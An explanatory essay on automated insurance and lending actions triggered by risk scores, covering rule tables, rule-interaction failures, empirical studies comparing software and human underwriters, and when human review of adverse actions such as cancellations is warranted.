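# Automatic actions triggered by risk scores in insurance and emergency response, and the case for human review

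## How a risk score sets off an automatic action

Insurance companies and emergency services use software that estimates a risk and then acts on the estimate by rule. A home insurer's system may raise a premium or end a policy when a model rates the house as likely to produce a claim. Systems with similar rules brake trains or call the police. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number that a model gives to a person, property or event to express how likely or how costly a bad outcome is. The software acts on the score through a condition-action rule, which is a stored instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do this".

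Some people think these actions should need no human approval, because automatic rules are fast and treat similar cases alike. Others want a person to approve any harmful action before it takes effect. Critics of human approval reply that it often protects nobody, because approvers tend to accept the recommendation on the screen. The best approach probably differs by action, depending on how often the scores are wrong, how much harm a delay would do, and whether anyone can find a mistake and undo it.

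When US state regulators surveyed 194 home insurers, 47% reported using AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and 35% in rating (setting the price), according to the trade outlet InsuranceNewsNet. These figures cover any use of AI, including tools that only advise a human underwriter, so they don't measure how many insurers let software act alone.

### From the data to the letter

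For example, sixty days before the policy on a house expires, the insurer's system gathers the address, building materials, roof age, past claims and perhaps an aerial photograph. A model uses this data to produce a score of 14, meaning a 14% chance of a claim in the coming year. The software checks the score against a list of stored rules and finds that it matches the rule for scores from 10 to below 25. The system then raises the premium on file from $1,800 to $2,070. A separate program detects the changed record, prints a notice and sends it to the mailroom. The owner first learns of the increase when the notice arrives.

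The trigger is the condition that sets off the action, and the threshold is the score at which that condition is met, here 10.

The model and the rule can go wrong in different ways. The insurer can check the model's estimate by waiting a year and counting the claims from houses that scored 14. It can't check the 15% surcharge this way, because the surcharge is a choice somebody at the company made. Another company with the same model could send an inspector at 14, or do nothing. A better model could settle an owner's complaint that the house is safer than the score suggests, but it would not help an owner who accepts the 14% and objects to paying $270 for it.

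### The same chain as mathematics

Johnson, Tucker and Wang (2018), in *Monitoring and Intervention*, gave this chain a formal description. They wanted one scheme for any system that watches something and responds to it, whether the thing watched is a rented cloud server or an offender wearing an electronic tag. In their scheme an entity *e* has characteristics χ, the relevant facts about it. The system observes some attribute *P* of the entity's behaviour and reaches a judgement *j*, which can be a yes or no, a number, or a colour. It stores the four together as a record (*e*, χ, *P*, *j*). Three definitions then do the work:

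- A trigger condition *tc* maps a judgement to true or false.
- An action *act* maps the entity's characteristics to new characteristics.
- An intervention pairs the two, written *tc* → *act*.

An intervention changes a record (*e*, χ) to (*e*, *act*(χ)) if *tc*(*j*) is true and leaves it unchanged otherwise. For the house above, the score *j* is 14, *tc* is true for scores of at least 10 and below 25, and *act* multiplies the premium on file by 1.15.

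Under these definitions, the trigger's only input is the judgement. Other information in the file, such as a record of new wiring or a photograph from before the roof repair, does not affect the action unless the judgement reflects it.

The action changes only a record. Johnson and colleagues put the phone call, the letter and the visit from an officer into a separate "intervention infrastructure", which receives a notification and responds to it. An organisation can therefore hold a case after the record changes and have somebody review it before anyone calls, writes or visits. The scheme also forms a loop, because new characteristics can change the entity's behaviour, which the system then observes again. An owner who gets a higher premium may respond by cutting cover or leaving repairs undone, and next year's score may reflect that.

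The worked example is a device that monitors an offender's blood alcohol. The court sets a limit, the device takes readings at fixed intervals, and the system looks at the highest reading in the period. The status is green if that reading is below the limit by more than an error margin, red if it is above the limit by more than the margin, and amber if it is in between. If one scheduled reading is missing, the highest value is undefined and the status becomes "absent". Every status except green fires the trigger. A single missing reading among otherwise clean ones therefore fires it just as a red status does, although the stored status still distinguishes the two, so the people downstream can respond differently. The people who write the rule decide how it treats a missing reading.

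An earlier, looser sketch of an alcohol monitor in the same paper shows how easily a rule can leave a gap. The limit is 0.02%, and a reading between 0.015% and 0.025% triggers the rule. Taken literally, the rule would not trigger at 0.08%, the legal limit for drivers in England and Wales. The formal version fixes this, but in a list of several hundred rules, a similar gap could go unnoticed for a long time.

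### Where the rules come from

Condition-action rules are much older than the models whose scores now trigger them. The logician Emil Post proposed "production systems" as a general way of computing in 1943, and artificial intelligence researchers took them up in the following decades. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe three parts of such a system: a set of rules, a database of facts, and an interpreter that finds a rule whose condition matches the facts, carries out its action and starts again. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that reasoned about infections, combined rules with uncertain estimates. It gave each fact a number from −1 to 1 to show how firmly the evidence supported it, so it might record that an organism was *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.8.

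Because no rule calls another directly, an expert could add a rule about one disease without rewriting the rest, just as an insurer can now add a row about wood stoves. But people found it hard to see what the whole set of rules would do. Davis and King called the step-by-step behaviour of such systems "often rather opaque", even on simple tasks, because a reader has to keep the entire database in mind and scan every rule at every step.

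Designers then built the same idea into the databases where companies keep their records. Paton and Díaz's 1999 survey, *Active Database Systems*, describes the event-condition-action rule. When an event occurs, such as a change to a record, the system tests a condition and runs an action if the condition is true. A rule without an event is called a condition-action rule. The survey's opening example is a railway that wants to add a coach when the spare seats on a train fall below a threshold a month before departure. The railway could write that check into every booking program, or run a separate program that checks the seat count periodically. Checking too often costs money, but if the checks are too far apart, the railway turns passengers away. A rule inside the database can run as soon as a seat is sold.

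An insurer has the same choice, with greater consequences. It can run its rules once a year, at renewal, or whenever a policyholder's file changes. In the second case, a new aerial photograph in July can trigger an action that month.

### A rule table for a home insurer

The insurer and thresholds in the following table are invented. Choosing real thresholds is a separate problem. The score is the percentage chance of a claim in the coming year.

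| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Score below 10 | Renew at the current premium |
| B | Score from 10 to below 25, and premium not yet raised for this renewal | Renew and raise the premium by 15% |
| C | Age of roof missing from the file | Request documents and start a 30-day clock |
| D | Two or more paid claims in three years | Refer to an underwriter |
| E | Score of 25 or more | Do not renew |
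| F | Documents requested, and 30 days gone without them | Do not renew |

In rule D, referral means sending a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Rules B, E and F carry out adverse actions, which leave the policyholder worse off.

Ruth Pruitt has a twelve-year-old roof, no claims and a score of 14. Only rule B matches, so her premium rises from $1,800 to $2,070 without anyone at the company opening her file.

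Tom Dahl has a score of 31 and two paid claims in the last three years, one for a burst pipe and one for hail. His file matches rule D, which refers him to an underwriter, and also rule E, which ends his insurance. The table as printed does not settle which of them applies. The software needs a further instruction for that, and a standard list of such instructions exists. OMG, the Object Management Group, a standards body for business software, calls them "hit policies":

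- Under "unique", only one row may ever match, so Dahl's file shows that the table is faulty.
- Under "any", several rows may match provided they have the same output, and these two do not.
- Under "priority", the company ranks the possible outputs in advance. If it has put "do not renew" at the top, Dahl gets the letter.
- Under "first", the topmost matching row wins. Rule D stands above rule E, so an underwriter gets the file.
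- Under "collect", the system returns both outputs. Unless something downstream reconciles them, it may open a task for the underwriter and print the non-renewal letter on the same night.

Under the first-match policy, whether a person looks at Dahl's case depends on the order of two rows in a table. Someone tidying the table could swap them without meaning to change anything. Red Hat, the company behind the Drools rule engine, notes that first-match tables are still common but not good practice, largely because their meaning depends on row order. Davis and King list other methods used in expert systems, such as picking the most specific rule or the rule that involves the most recently updated fact. Under the latter, the outcome for Dahl would depend on whether the claims file or the score had changed more recently. MYCIN generally ran every relevant rule because its designers wanted all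 the evidence weighed, an approach better suited to gathering evidence for a diagnosis than to sending letters.

Missing data cause a different problem. Suppose Pruitt's file lacks the age of her roof, and the model cannot produce a score without it. Rules A, B and E then have no score to test, so only rule C fires, and the system asks her for documents. If the request goes to an old address and thirty days pass without a reply, rule F fires and she loses her insurance, even though nobody estimated that her house was dangerous. Rule C's action created the condition for rule F.

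The model might instead fill the gap with the typical roof age for her street and return a score of 14 as before. Rules B and C then both match, and the system may raise her premium and also start the clock. If an item other than the roof age is missing and the model therefore returns no score, no row matches and the policy approaches its end date without a decision. Many tables have a last row for cases that no other row covers, and for an insurer the cautious entry there would be a referral.

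### When one rule sets off another

Rule F stops once it has fired, but Rule B stops only because its condition includes the clause "premium not yet raised for this renewal". Suppose the software runs the table every night and the rule's condition is only "score from 10 to below 25". Pruitt's score is still 14 on the second night, so her premium goes up another 15%, to $2,380.50. After ten nights it is about $7,282.

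Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, describe two properties that a programmer should check before installing a set of rules. Termination means that the rules cannot keep activating one another forever. Confluence means that the final state of the database does not depend on the order in which the software runs the active rules.

Working through their bank examples shows how confluence fails. One rule raises any interest rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Once the bank has more than 1,000 customers in San Francisco, a second rule adds one percentage point to those customers' accounts that hold over $5,000 and have a rate below 3%. The final rate on a San Francisco account with $6,000 at 1.5% depends on which rule runs first, and perhaps nobody chose that order. If the first rule runs before the second, the rate rises to 2% and then to 3%. If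 the second rule runs first, the rate rises to 2.5% and stays there, because it is then too high for the first rule to apply.

Other pairs of rules do no harm. For example, a third rule sets the interest rate to zero on any account that has less than $500 and a rate above zero. The rate ends at zero whether or not the raise to 2% comes first, and the rule doesn't fire again because the rate is no longer above zero.

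Paton and Díaz describe a simple test for endless loops. Each rule is drawn as a point, with an arrow from one rule to another wherever the first rule's action could trigger the second. If the arrows form a circle, the rules may run for ever. The test can give false alarms, since some circles never cause an endless loop in practice. Paton and Díaz also point out a problem that confluence does not cover. Two rules may share a trigger, with one sending the user a message and the other aborting the whole transaction. The database ends up the same in either order, but if the message goes first, the user is told about something that never happened. An insurer can quickly restore a record but cannot take back a posted letter, and the person who reads it may already have bought a more expensive policy elsewhere.

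### Four things that can happen to a policy

People use the word "cancelled" for several different actions. A rate change continues the policy at a different price. In a non-renewal, the insurer declines to extend the policy at the end of its term. Cancellation ends the policy during the term. Rescission voids the policy as if it had never existed.

Suppose Dahl's policy runs from March to the end of February, and in October a storm does $22,000 of damage to his roof. If the insurer has decided not to renew, he still has cover in October and the insurer owes him for the damage, less any deductible. If it cancelled the policy in September, he had no cover on the day of the storm. If it rescinds the policy in November, perhaps after finding that his application gave the wrong age for the roof, the October claim fails even though he had a paid-up policy when the storm came. Rescission is the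 worst of the four to suffer by mistake because it applies retroactively. A person who learns of a non-renewal in time can look for another insurer, but a person whose policy is rescinded after a storm can't buy cover for the damage already done.

A single rule can produce more than one of these. Rule F has the action "do not renew". If Pruitt's file reaches the table only twenty days before her policy ends, and the system renews it while the document clock is still running, rule F fires on a policy that has begun a new term. Carrying out the action immediately would then amount to cancellation, which is a different harm from non-renewal, even though the wording in the table is the same.

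### An early digital underwriter

In December 2002 the insurer Genworth Financial began using a program that its developers called a digital underwriter to handle applications for long-term care insurance, which pays for services such as home nursing in old age. Until then a human underwriter had read every application and either placed the applicant in a rate class, which set the premium, or turned the applicant down. Different underwriters could put similar applicants in different classes, and the company wanted more consistency.

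In the new process, staff typed the contents of scanned forms into web pages. The rules engine then decided which rate class each application belonged in, whether to order more information, and whether to send the application to a person. The rules used fuzzy logic, in which the truth of a statement can have any value from 0 to 1. For example, an applicant's blood pressure might meet the limit for the best class to a degree of 0.9 and their cholesterol to a degree of 0.8. If the engine takes the lowest value, the applicant fits the class to a degree of 0.8. The engine checked the classes from best to worst and stopped at the first one whose threshold the applicant passed.

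Genworth's underwriters had been uneasy with strict true-or-false rules because a tiny change in one reading could move an applicant into a different class. Fuzzy logic reduced this problem, since a slightly high reading on one measure no longer ruled out a class by itself. But the calculation still ended in a threshold, so a tiny change could still decide the outcome for an applicant close to it.

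The developers automated the easy cases first. The first version handled applicants with no medical impairments, and the second added high blood pressure and diabetes. Several engines could assess the same applicant, one for the application form and others for particular illnesses. If their results put the applicant in different premium classes, the system used the class with the highest premium. A single engine's referral was enough to send the case to a human underwriter.

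Free text was a common obstacle to automation because a person had to read any comment a typist added to a form, although about 70% of the comments in a large sample were harmless. The developers wrote a parser to recognise harmless phrases. They were strict only about passing a serious comment as harmless, which could lead to a wrong decision, because sending a harmless one to an underwriter took just a few minutes. In a test on 36,635 phrases, the final parser made neither error. However, the same staff had written both the phrases used to build the parser and those used to test it, so it might have done worse on other people's notes.

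By 2004 the system fully automated 19% of long-term care applications, up from 12% for the first version. The company put its accuracy on those at nearly 100%, but they were the easiest cases, and accuracy meant matching what an expert underwriter would have decided, not predicting whether the applicant would later need care. Underwriters at first checked every decision the engine made. After about a month of correct results they cut this to a quarter of the cases, then to a tenth, and eventually to about one in twenty.

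In the first two versions, an underwriter who received a referred case started from nothing. Even if six engines had suggested the same rate class and a seventh had referred the case to a human, the underwriter saw none of those results. The developers considered this wasteful and designed a screen to show each engine's suggestion and the reason for the referral. The screen would have saved time, but underwriters would no longer have formed their opinions without seeing the software's. The same choice between saving time and keeping the second opinion independent comes up wherever people review what software proposes.

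### A prototype from 2026

More than twenty years later, *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) presented a prototype for business insurance that uses language models for the reading and typing. Several software agents, each with its own task, pass a case along a fixed route. Some run on Google's Gemma 2, a small model that handles private data on the insurer's own machine. Others use a larger Claude model in the cloud, which receives only anonymised scores.

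Partway through the process, the system checks each case against ten underwriting rules. Six are hard stops, such as a fleet of more than 20 vehicles, and any of them sends the case to a person, whatever the system's confidence score. The other four are warnings, which lower that score. If it falls below 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, the case also goes to a person. Ordinary code tests the hard stops, and a language model assesses the warnings.

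Singh and Bhowmick follow one case all the way through. A courier firm in Chicago with three vans applies for cover. Its main driver has a drunk-driving offence from 2021, a reckless driving offence from 2022 and an at-fault accident from 2023. One agent extracts three major violations from the application. Three more agents then rate the firm's risk as low, medium, high or "decline". The first rates the vans medium, and the second rates the driver "decline". The third, which assesses the business, looks for a federal safety rating but finds none, because the firm gave no registration number, and it rates the business medium with reduced confidence.

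The system next applies the driver rule, which stops any application where a driver has two or more major violations in three years. The code compares the driver's three violations with the threshold of two, and the check fails. The pricing agents never run. Instead, the system puts together a package for an underwriter with the rule the application broke, the evidence and a recommendation to decline. The whole run took 197.5 seconds.

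The missing rating had a milder effect in the prototype than a missing reading has in the alcohol monitor. The prototype has a hard stop for firms with a poor federal safety rating, but a missing rating does not trigger it. A missing rating only lowers confidence, although enough gaps together may lead to human review. Either treatment can be defended, but in the prototype, at least until someone noticed the omission, a haulier with a bad record would do better by leaving the registration number off the form.

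The hard stops also depend on the accuracy of the fields they test. The code receives the number of violations, three, but not their dates. For an application made in 2026, at most one of the driver's violations would fall within the last three years, but the rule would still fire if the extracted field held a three. Singh and Bhowmick acknowledge the general weakness, saying that a hard stop can be wrong only if the field was extracted incorrectly.

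They tested the prototype on 20 invented cases. It got all six hard-stop cases right. A single prompt to a Claude model got five, missing the courier's driver and quoting a premium of $5,200. But the single prompt did slightly better over all 20 cases, with 75% correct against 70%. The prototype handled only two of the six warning cases correctly, and two of the four cases where low confidence should have brought in a person. Gemma 2, a 2024 model, made the judgements in those groups, so a newer model might well do better. One expert set the correct answers, and the outside databases were stand-ins that returned random data. The test gives a decent reason to put clear prohibitions into plain code, but little idea of how often such a system would be wrong about real businesses.

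### Where a person can stand

Genworth and the prototype's designers both kept people in the process but changed their role. People can have four main roles in such a system. They can write the rule, approve each action before it happens (a human in the loop), watch automatic actions and stop or reverse them if needed (a human on the loop), or hear appeals from those already affected.

Dahl's non-renewal would be handled differently under each arrangement. If people only write the rules, his letter goes out under a rule set before anyone at the company had heard of him. With a human in the loop, an underwriter opens his file, may find that he has since replaced the pipes, and can keep him insured. This is an override, a decision to depart from what the score or the rule prescribes. With a human on the loop, Dahl may be one line in a list of four hundred non-renewals on the underwriter's screen,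 all set to go out at midnight. If the company offers only an appeal, Dahl has to open the letter, work out what is wrong with it and write back, possibly while looking for another insurer.

Most working systems mix these positions, and they often treat favorable and unfavorable results differently. The 2026 prototype approves clean applications without human review and sends every hard stop to an underwriter. Genworth's engine decided the easy cases alone, and underwriters audited a sample afterwards. The audits could improve the rules but came too late to stop a letter from going out. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) reported that, in the regulators' survey of home insurers, most fraud-detection models for referring claims to investigators augmented a human decision. "Augmented" could mean that an investigator reads the whole claim and treats the score as one item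 among many, or that an investigator spends a minute on each flagged claim in a queue.

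## The case for letting the rules act without review

If an underwriter has to approve Tom Dahl's non-renewal, the outcome depends partly on which underwriter opens the file. One might take his word that he has replaced the pipes, and another might want to see the plumber's invoice. People who would let the rules act alone argue that a fixed rule avoids this variation by giving similar cases the same answer, at almost no cost. They also argue that a company can test the rule on last year's files before it affects anybody.

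### How much underwriters disagree

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues measured this variation through "noise audits" at two unnamed financial services firms, described in *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016). Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day assigning dollar values to two to four cases each. Nobody told them the study was about consistency.

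The researchers calculated a noise index for every pair of employees by dividing the difference between their two assessments by the average of the two. Assessments of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average index was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. It was about the same among people with five or more years in the job, at 46% and 62%.

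The better-known figures come from a 2021 book, also called *Noise*, by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A strategy+business review, *How noisy is your company?* (2021), reports that the median difference at one insurer was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters valuing the same claim. These may be the same audits with medians in place of averages, so it's safer not to count them as separate evidence. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* puts the number of underwriters at 48 and gives the example of a premium of $9,500 from one underwriter and $16,700 from another. That pair is typical, because the gap is 55% of the average of the two premiums. If the right price lies halfway between, the two mistakes don't cancel out, because the low quote brings in business that loses money and the high one drives a customer away.

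In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gave the arithmetic behind the argument:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. If a group of underwriters gets a premium right on average, but with a spread (standard deviation) of $3,000, their mean squared error is 9 million. A crude rule that always overcharges by $2,000 has no noise and a mean squared error of 4 million, so it does better than the underwriters. If the rule overcharges by $4,000, its mean squared error is 16 million and the underwriters do better.

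A noise audit measures how much people's judgements scatter, without anybody knowing the right answer. That makes it easy to run, but it can't show which of these situations a company is in or whether a rule would be more accurate. A company could also keep its underwriters and average their judgements. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said that using twelve underwriters on one risk would remove the noise and leave the bias, so the only question was cost. Strictly, averaging twelve independent judgements would only reduce the noise, dividing the spread by the square root of twelve, which would bring $3,000 down to about $870.

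Kahneman told Nesterak that "a simple rule will not do" for underwriters. He recommended instead that underwriters follow a more disciplined process, judging each aspect of a case separately before forming an overall view. The files used in the audits took hours to read, and such files are the hardest to turn into rules. Ordinary car and home renewals are much easier to automate, but insurers already price most of them by formula, so there is less noise left to remove.

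### Formulas against experts

Kahneman and colleagues count several hundred studies over sixty years that tested whether formulas predict better than people, on questions ranging from how long cancer patients would live to which graduate students would succeed. The formulas were more accurate in about half of them and roughly tied with people in the rest. Kahneman and colleagues count the ties as wins for the formulas too, because formulas cost less.

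The formulas can be simple. To build a "reasoned rule", a company picks six to eight variables that are clearly related to the outcome, gives each the same weight and adds them up. For a loan, assets would count in the applicant's favour and liabilities against. In many settings, such rules predict about as well as statistical models fitted to thousands of past outcomes. Much of their advantage over human judgment seems to come from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

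These contests were mostly about prediction. They support using the model, rather than an underwriter, to estimate that Dahl's house has a 31% chance of a claim, but they have no bearing on whether he should lose his policy at 31%. Kahneman and colleagues also wanted managers to watch individual decisions and to have the authority to override the formula in clear-cut cases.

### Two million car-loan applications

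The best evidence on decisions comes from lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application, with even odds, to the automated system or a human underwriter. This process covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and led to 140,000 loans.

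The loans that human underwriters approved earned a 26.4% profit, and those that the software approved earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, a relative drop of 6.8%. Their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, and still 0.29 points higher after Jansen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the borrowers and their cars. Some of the extra profit therefore probably came from charging similar people more.

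Part of the gap arose at a threshold in the lender's rules, which required special approval and a higher interest rate when a loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. The lender's underwriters were bidding against other lenders for each deal, and they approved an unusual number of risky borrowers just under that line, at lower rates. After three years, the software's loans in that band had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. Unlike the software, an underwriter who wants to win deals has a reason to be generous where the rules are loosest.

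In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, the software and the underwriters performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. Designers usually automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to people, as Genworth did. If the same holds for insurance, this practice gives people the cases where their judgment helps least.

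It may not hold even for car loans when conditions change. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied two lenders, Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, whose use of automation jumps at certain credit scores. At Nissan, a borrower with a score just above 720 was 16 percentage points more likely to get an automated decision than one just below. Borrowers on either side of a cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a difference in defaults can be attributed to how the decision was made. Khoei found no significant difference before the COVID-19 pandemic. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 3.6 points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three.

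The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and the 14.3 points apply to the small share of borrowers whose underwriting method depended on which side of the line they were on. But the explanation is plausible. Human underwriters cut loan amounts, shortened terms and stopped trusting credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated, while the models still applied rules learned from calmer years. Lenders that used both methods shifted only a little work to people because they had too few underwriters. A company that dismisses its reviewers in good times may not be able to get them back quickly in a crisis.

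### What insurers have found

Insurers have no experiment as good as the car-loan study. The nearest thing is accelerated underwriting, in which a life insurer decides some applications from electronic data without the usual medical examination. US insurers have done this for over a decade. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting* explains that the programmes still lack enough mortality data to show how well they work, so insurers check them by sending a random sample of eligible applicants through full underwriting or by auditing policies after issuing them.

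The checks estimate "mortality slippage", the extra deaths an insurer should expect because the faster process put people in the wrong risk class or accepted people it should have declined. The Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting*, a review of eleven years of monitoring data, reports that slippage has gradually risen. Some of the rise comes from newer programmes joining the data, but among programmes with several years of results, more got worse than got better. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, trace most slippage to people whom a traditional underwriter would have declined.

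Insurers can reasonably accept these figures, even though they look bad for automation. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) treats slippage as a cost to weigh against the extra policies sold through a quicker process. Better data also reduce slippage, and *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) found that electronic health records helped most. Some of the measured slippage may not come from software errors, because it is measured against the judgement of human underwriters, who disagree with one another.

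Most of the mistakes in these studies favour the applicant. An insurer has a strong reason to audit for such mistakes, because it loses money when it wrongly accepts someone. The studies provide little information about people whom software wrongly turns away.

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that software still rarely makes the whole decision in business insurance. The appeal of automation is speed. Singh and Bhowmick compare their prototype's running times with a consultancy's benchmark for manual work. Six tasks, from reading the application to checking the adequacy of cover, take a person between 64 and 104 minutes in total, while the prototype's median times add up to about seven minutes. An hour of skilled work may be worth paying for when insuring a courier firm, but it is hardly worth it to decide whether one driver's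 premium should fall by $25.

### From a phone in the car to a premium

In usage-based car insurance, a phone app or a plug-in device records how a customer drives, usually for three to six months, and the insurer automatically adjusts the next premium based on that record. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 industry survey in which nearly one in five US drivers took part in such a scheme.

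The adjustment goes on top of an ordinary premium, which is itself the output of a formula. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, summarise it this way:

price = base rate × driver factor × vehicle factor × location factor × tier factor × coverage factor + loading

The driver factor reflects things like age. The tier factor comes from past claims, traffic violations and credit records, and the loading covers overheads and profit. Suppose Ruth Pruitt insures a car at a base rate of $200 for six months. The insurer multiplies that rate by 1.25 for the driver, 1.0 for the vehicle, 1.2 for the location, 0.9 for the tier and 1.2 for the coverage, then adds a loading of $36, so she pays $360.

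Pruitt now agrees to monitoring, so a device logs her trips and software turns them into a single score. Real scoring formulas are secret, so this example uses an invented one that adds 10 points for each hard brake per 100 miles and 1 point for each percent of her mileage driven after midnight. Pruitt brakes hard three times per 100 miles and drives 4% of her miles after midnight, so she scores 34. The insurer cuts the premium by 20% for scores below 20 and by 7% for scores from 20 to 50, and raises it by 8% for scores above 50. Pruitt's next premium therefore falls by 7%, to $334.80.

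Such scores are informative because claims are rare. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data filed a liability claim about once in ten years, so most people's claims records are blank and reveal little about how they drive. Jin and Vasserman studied a large insurer's voluntary monitoring scheme, using data on over a million customers. They sorted monitored drivers into five groups by score and counted their claims over the next six months. The groups ranged from 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers to 40% more, a difference underwriters could not have found from an application form.

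### Whether drivers improve

Supporters also argue that an automatic price gives people a reason to drive better. Jin and Vasserman found that monitoring reduced claims by about 30% while it lasted among drivers who accepted it. They compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored customers to allow for general trends. These drivers had volunteered, and people who expect to do badly tend not to, so the effect on other drivers would probably be smaller.

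*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) examined daily driving records from another scheme. After six months, customers braked hard 21% less often, though they drove as many miles as before. They improved more in states where premiums are typically higher, which suggests money was part of the reason. But the insurer had no driving records for customers who declined the device, so the study had no untreated group for comparison.

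Ebert and colleagues tested this more cleanly in a randomized experiment. They recorded the driving of recruits across the US for six weeks, then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for twelve weeks. Three groups got weekly feedback by text message and could earn up to $100 for driving safely, while the fourth got neither. Compared with the fourth group, the other three sped 11% to 13% less, braked hard 16% to 21% less and accelerated sharply 16% to 25% less. All four groups had the app on their phones, so being watched can't explain the difference. The gains lasted for the six weeks after the payments ended, but the app was still recording then, and in Jin and Vasserman's data, claims went back up once the device was gone.

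Handheld phone use did not change in that trial, but it fell in an earlier one with customers of Snapshot, an insurer's monitoring scheme. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, randomised 2,109 customers. Neither weekly feedback alone nor a reward of up to $50 alone reduced phone use. The two together cut it by 38 seconds per hour of driving, from a typical level of 216 seconds. A premium that goes up without a clear explanation may therefore cost drivers more without changing how they drive.

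### Why a price change is the easiest action to automate

A mistaken surcharge of 8% on Pruitt's $360 premium costs her $28.80. The insurer can refund it, and she stays insured while they argue. Because she is still a customer, the insurer will also see whether she has accidents, and after a year it can check whether drivers in the top band did cost 8% more.

The insurer has another chance to correct the mistake at the next renewal, but only if it scores her again. In the scheme that Jin and Vasserman studied, the insurer monitored customers once, when they joined, and applied the resulting discount or surcharge to later renewals too. Soleymanian and colleagues describe a similar design, except that the insurer never raised anyone's price above what it would otherwise have been. Under the first design, the insurer could in principle reverse a surcharge, but the rule includes no step for doing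 so. A driver who was monitored during a winter of night shifts could therefore pay a surcharge for years.

Small changes can also add up. An 8% surcharge at five renewals in a row raises a premium by 47%, though no single increase seems to warrant human review. A sensible rule would check the total change over several years as well as the latest change, and refer the case to an underwriter when the total gets large.

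### Checking the rule once

Supporters of automatic action usually want people to examine the rule carefully once, before it applies to everyone, rather than to remove people altogether. US car insurance already works roughly like this. Jin and Vasserman explain that insurers in every state except Wyoming have to publish filings that set out their pricing rules. Regulators look for prices that are too high for customers or too low for the insurer to pay its claims, and they can check the rating factors against past claims. They generally don't allow insurers to vary prices between groups of customers for reasons other than risk, and 15 states explicitly ban the practice.

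A reviewer of the whole plan can see problems that a reviewer of single cases can't. Pruitt's bill of $334.80 doesn't look wrong by itself, but someone with the full table can ask why late-night driving counts for so much, whether the claims data justify it, and how many of the people paying the surcharge are nurses and cleaners on their way home. Correcting the table also corrects every bill. Life insurance is moving towards this kind of review too. NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting* records that a committee of state regulators adopted guidance in August 2024 for reviewing the data sources and models behind accelerated programmes, including whether they discriminate unfairly.

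I would put the limit of this argument at the individual file, but the evidence puts it there too.

A regulator approves an insurer's plan without seeing the data it will later be applied to, such as a misleading aerial photograph of someone's roof. A September 2026 business feature, the Los Angeles Times' *Your Insurance Premium is Now Determined by Your Data*, warns companies that an insurer's satellite image may be out of date, or that its security rating may list a weakness they have already fixed. A fair rule that was thoroughly reviewed can therefore still act on false information. An approved plan can also become less reliable over time. The lending models that did badly in the pandemic had worked well enough before it.

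### When the action is a cancellation

The car-loan study measured success by the lender's profit, which doesn't include a refused applicant's loss. That loss may be modest for a borrower who can try another lender. But a homeowner whose insurer cancels a policy loses protection they were relying on, perhaps in a region where few other companies sell insurance. The underwriters in the study were also competing to make loans. An underwriter reviewing cancellations has different incentives, and might be too harsh or too careless instead of too generous.

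Cancelling a policy also makes it hard for the insurer to learn whether the decision was right. Kahneman and colleagues note that loan officers almost never find out what happened to the applicants they rejected. Similarly, an insurer that drops a house stops seeing its claims. If the model overrates the danger of a certain kind of roof, the company will gradually lose the customers whose lack of claims would have revealed the error. To check, it could keep insuring a random sample of flagged houses, much as life insurers send a random sample of applicants through full underwriting.

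Consistency can make such mistakes worse. If an insurer has 40,000 home policies and its program mistakes solar panels for roof damage on 3% of them, a rule that acts on those readings sends out 1,200 wrong notices in one night. Fifty underwriters would also make plenty of mistakes, but they would make different ones, and a few would probably recognise the solar panels. Defenders of the rule can answer that a shared error is easier to find and that one correction fixes all 1,200 cases. That is a good answer for premiums, which the company can refund, but a weaker one for cancellations, because some owners may have had a fire before the correction.

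High average accuracy is little reassurance to the people a rule flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 houses have a serious defect, and a model flags 200 houses, including 75 of the defective ones. It wrongly flags 125 houses and misses 25, so it is right about 98.5% of all the houses, but most of the owners who get a letter have homes with no serious defect.

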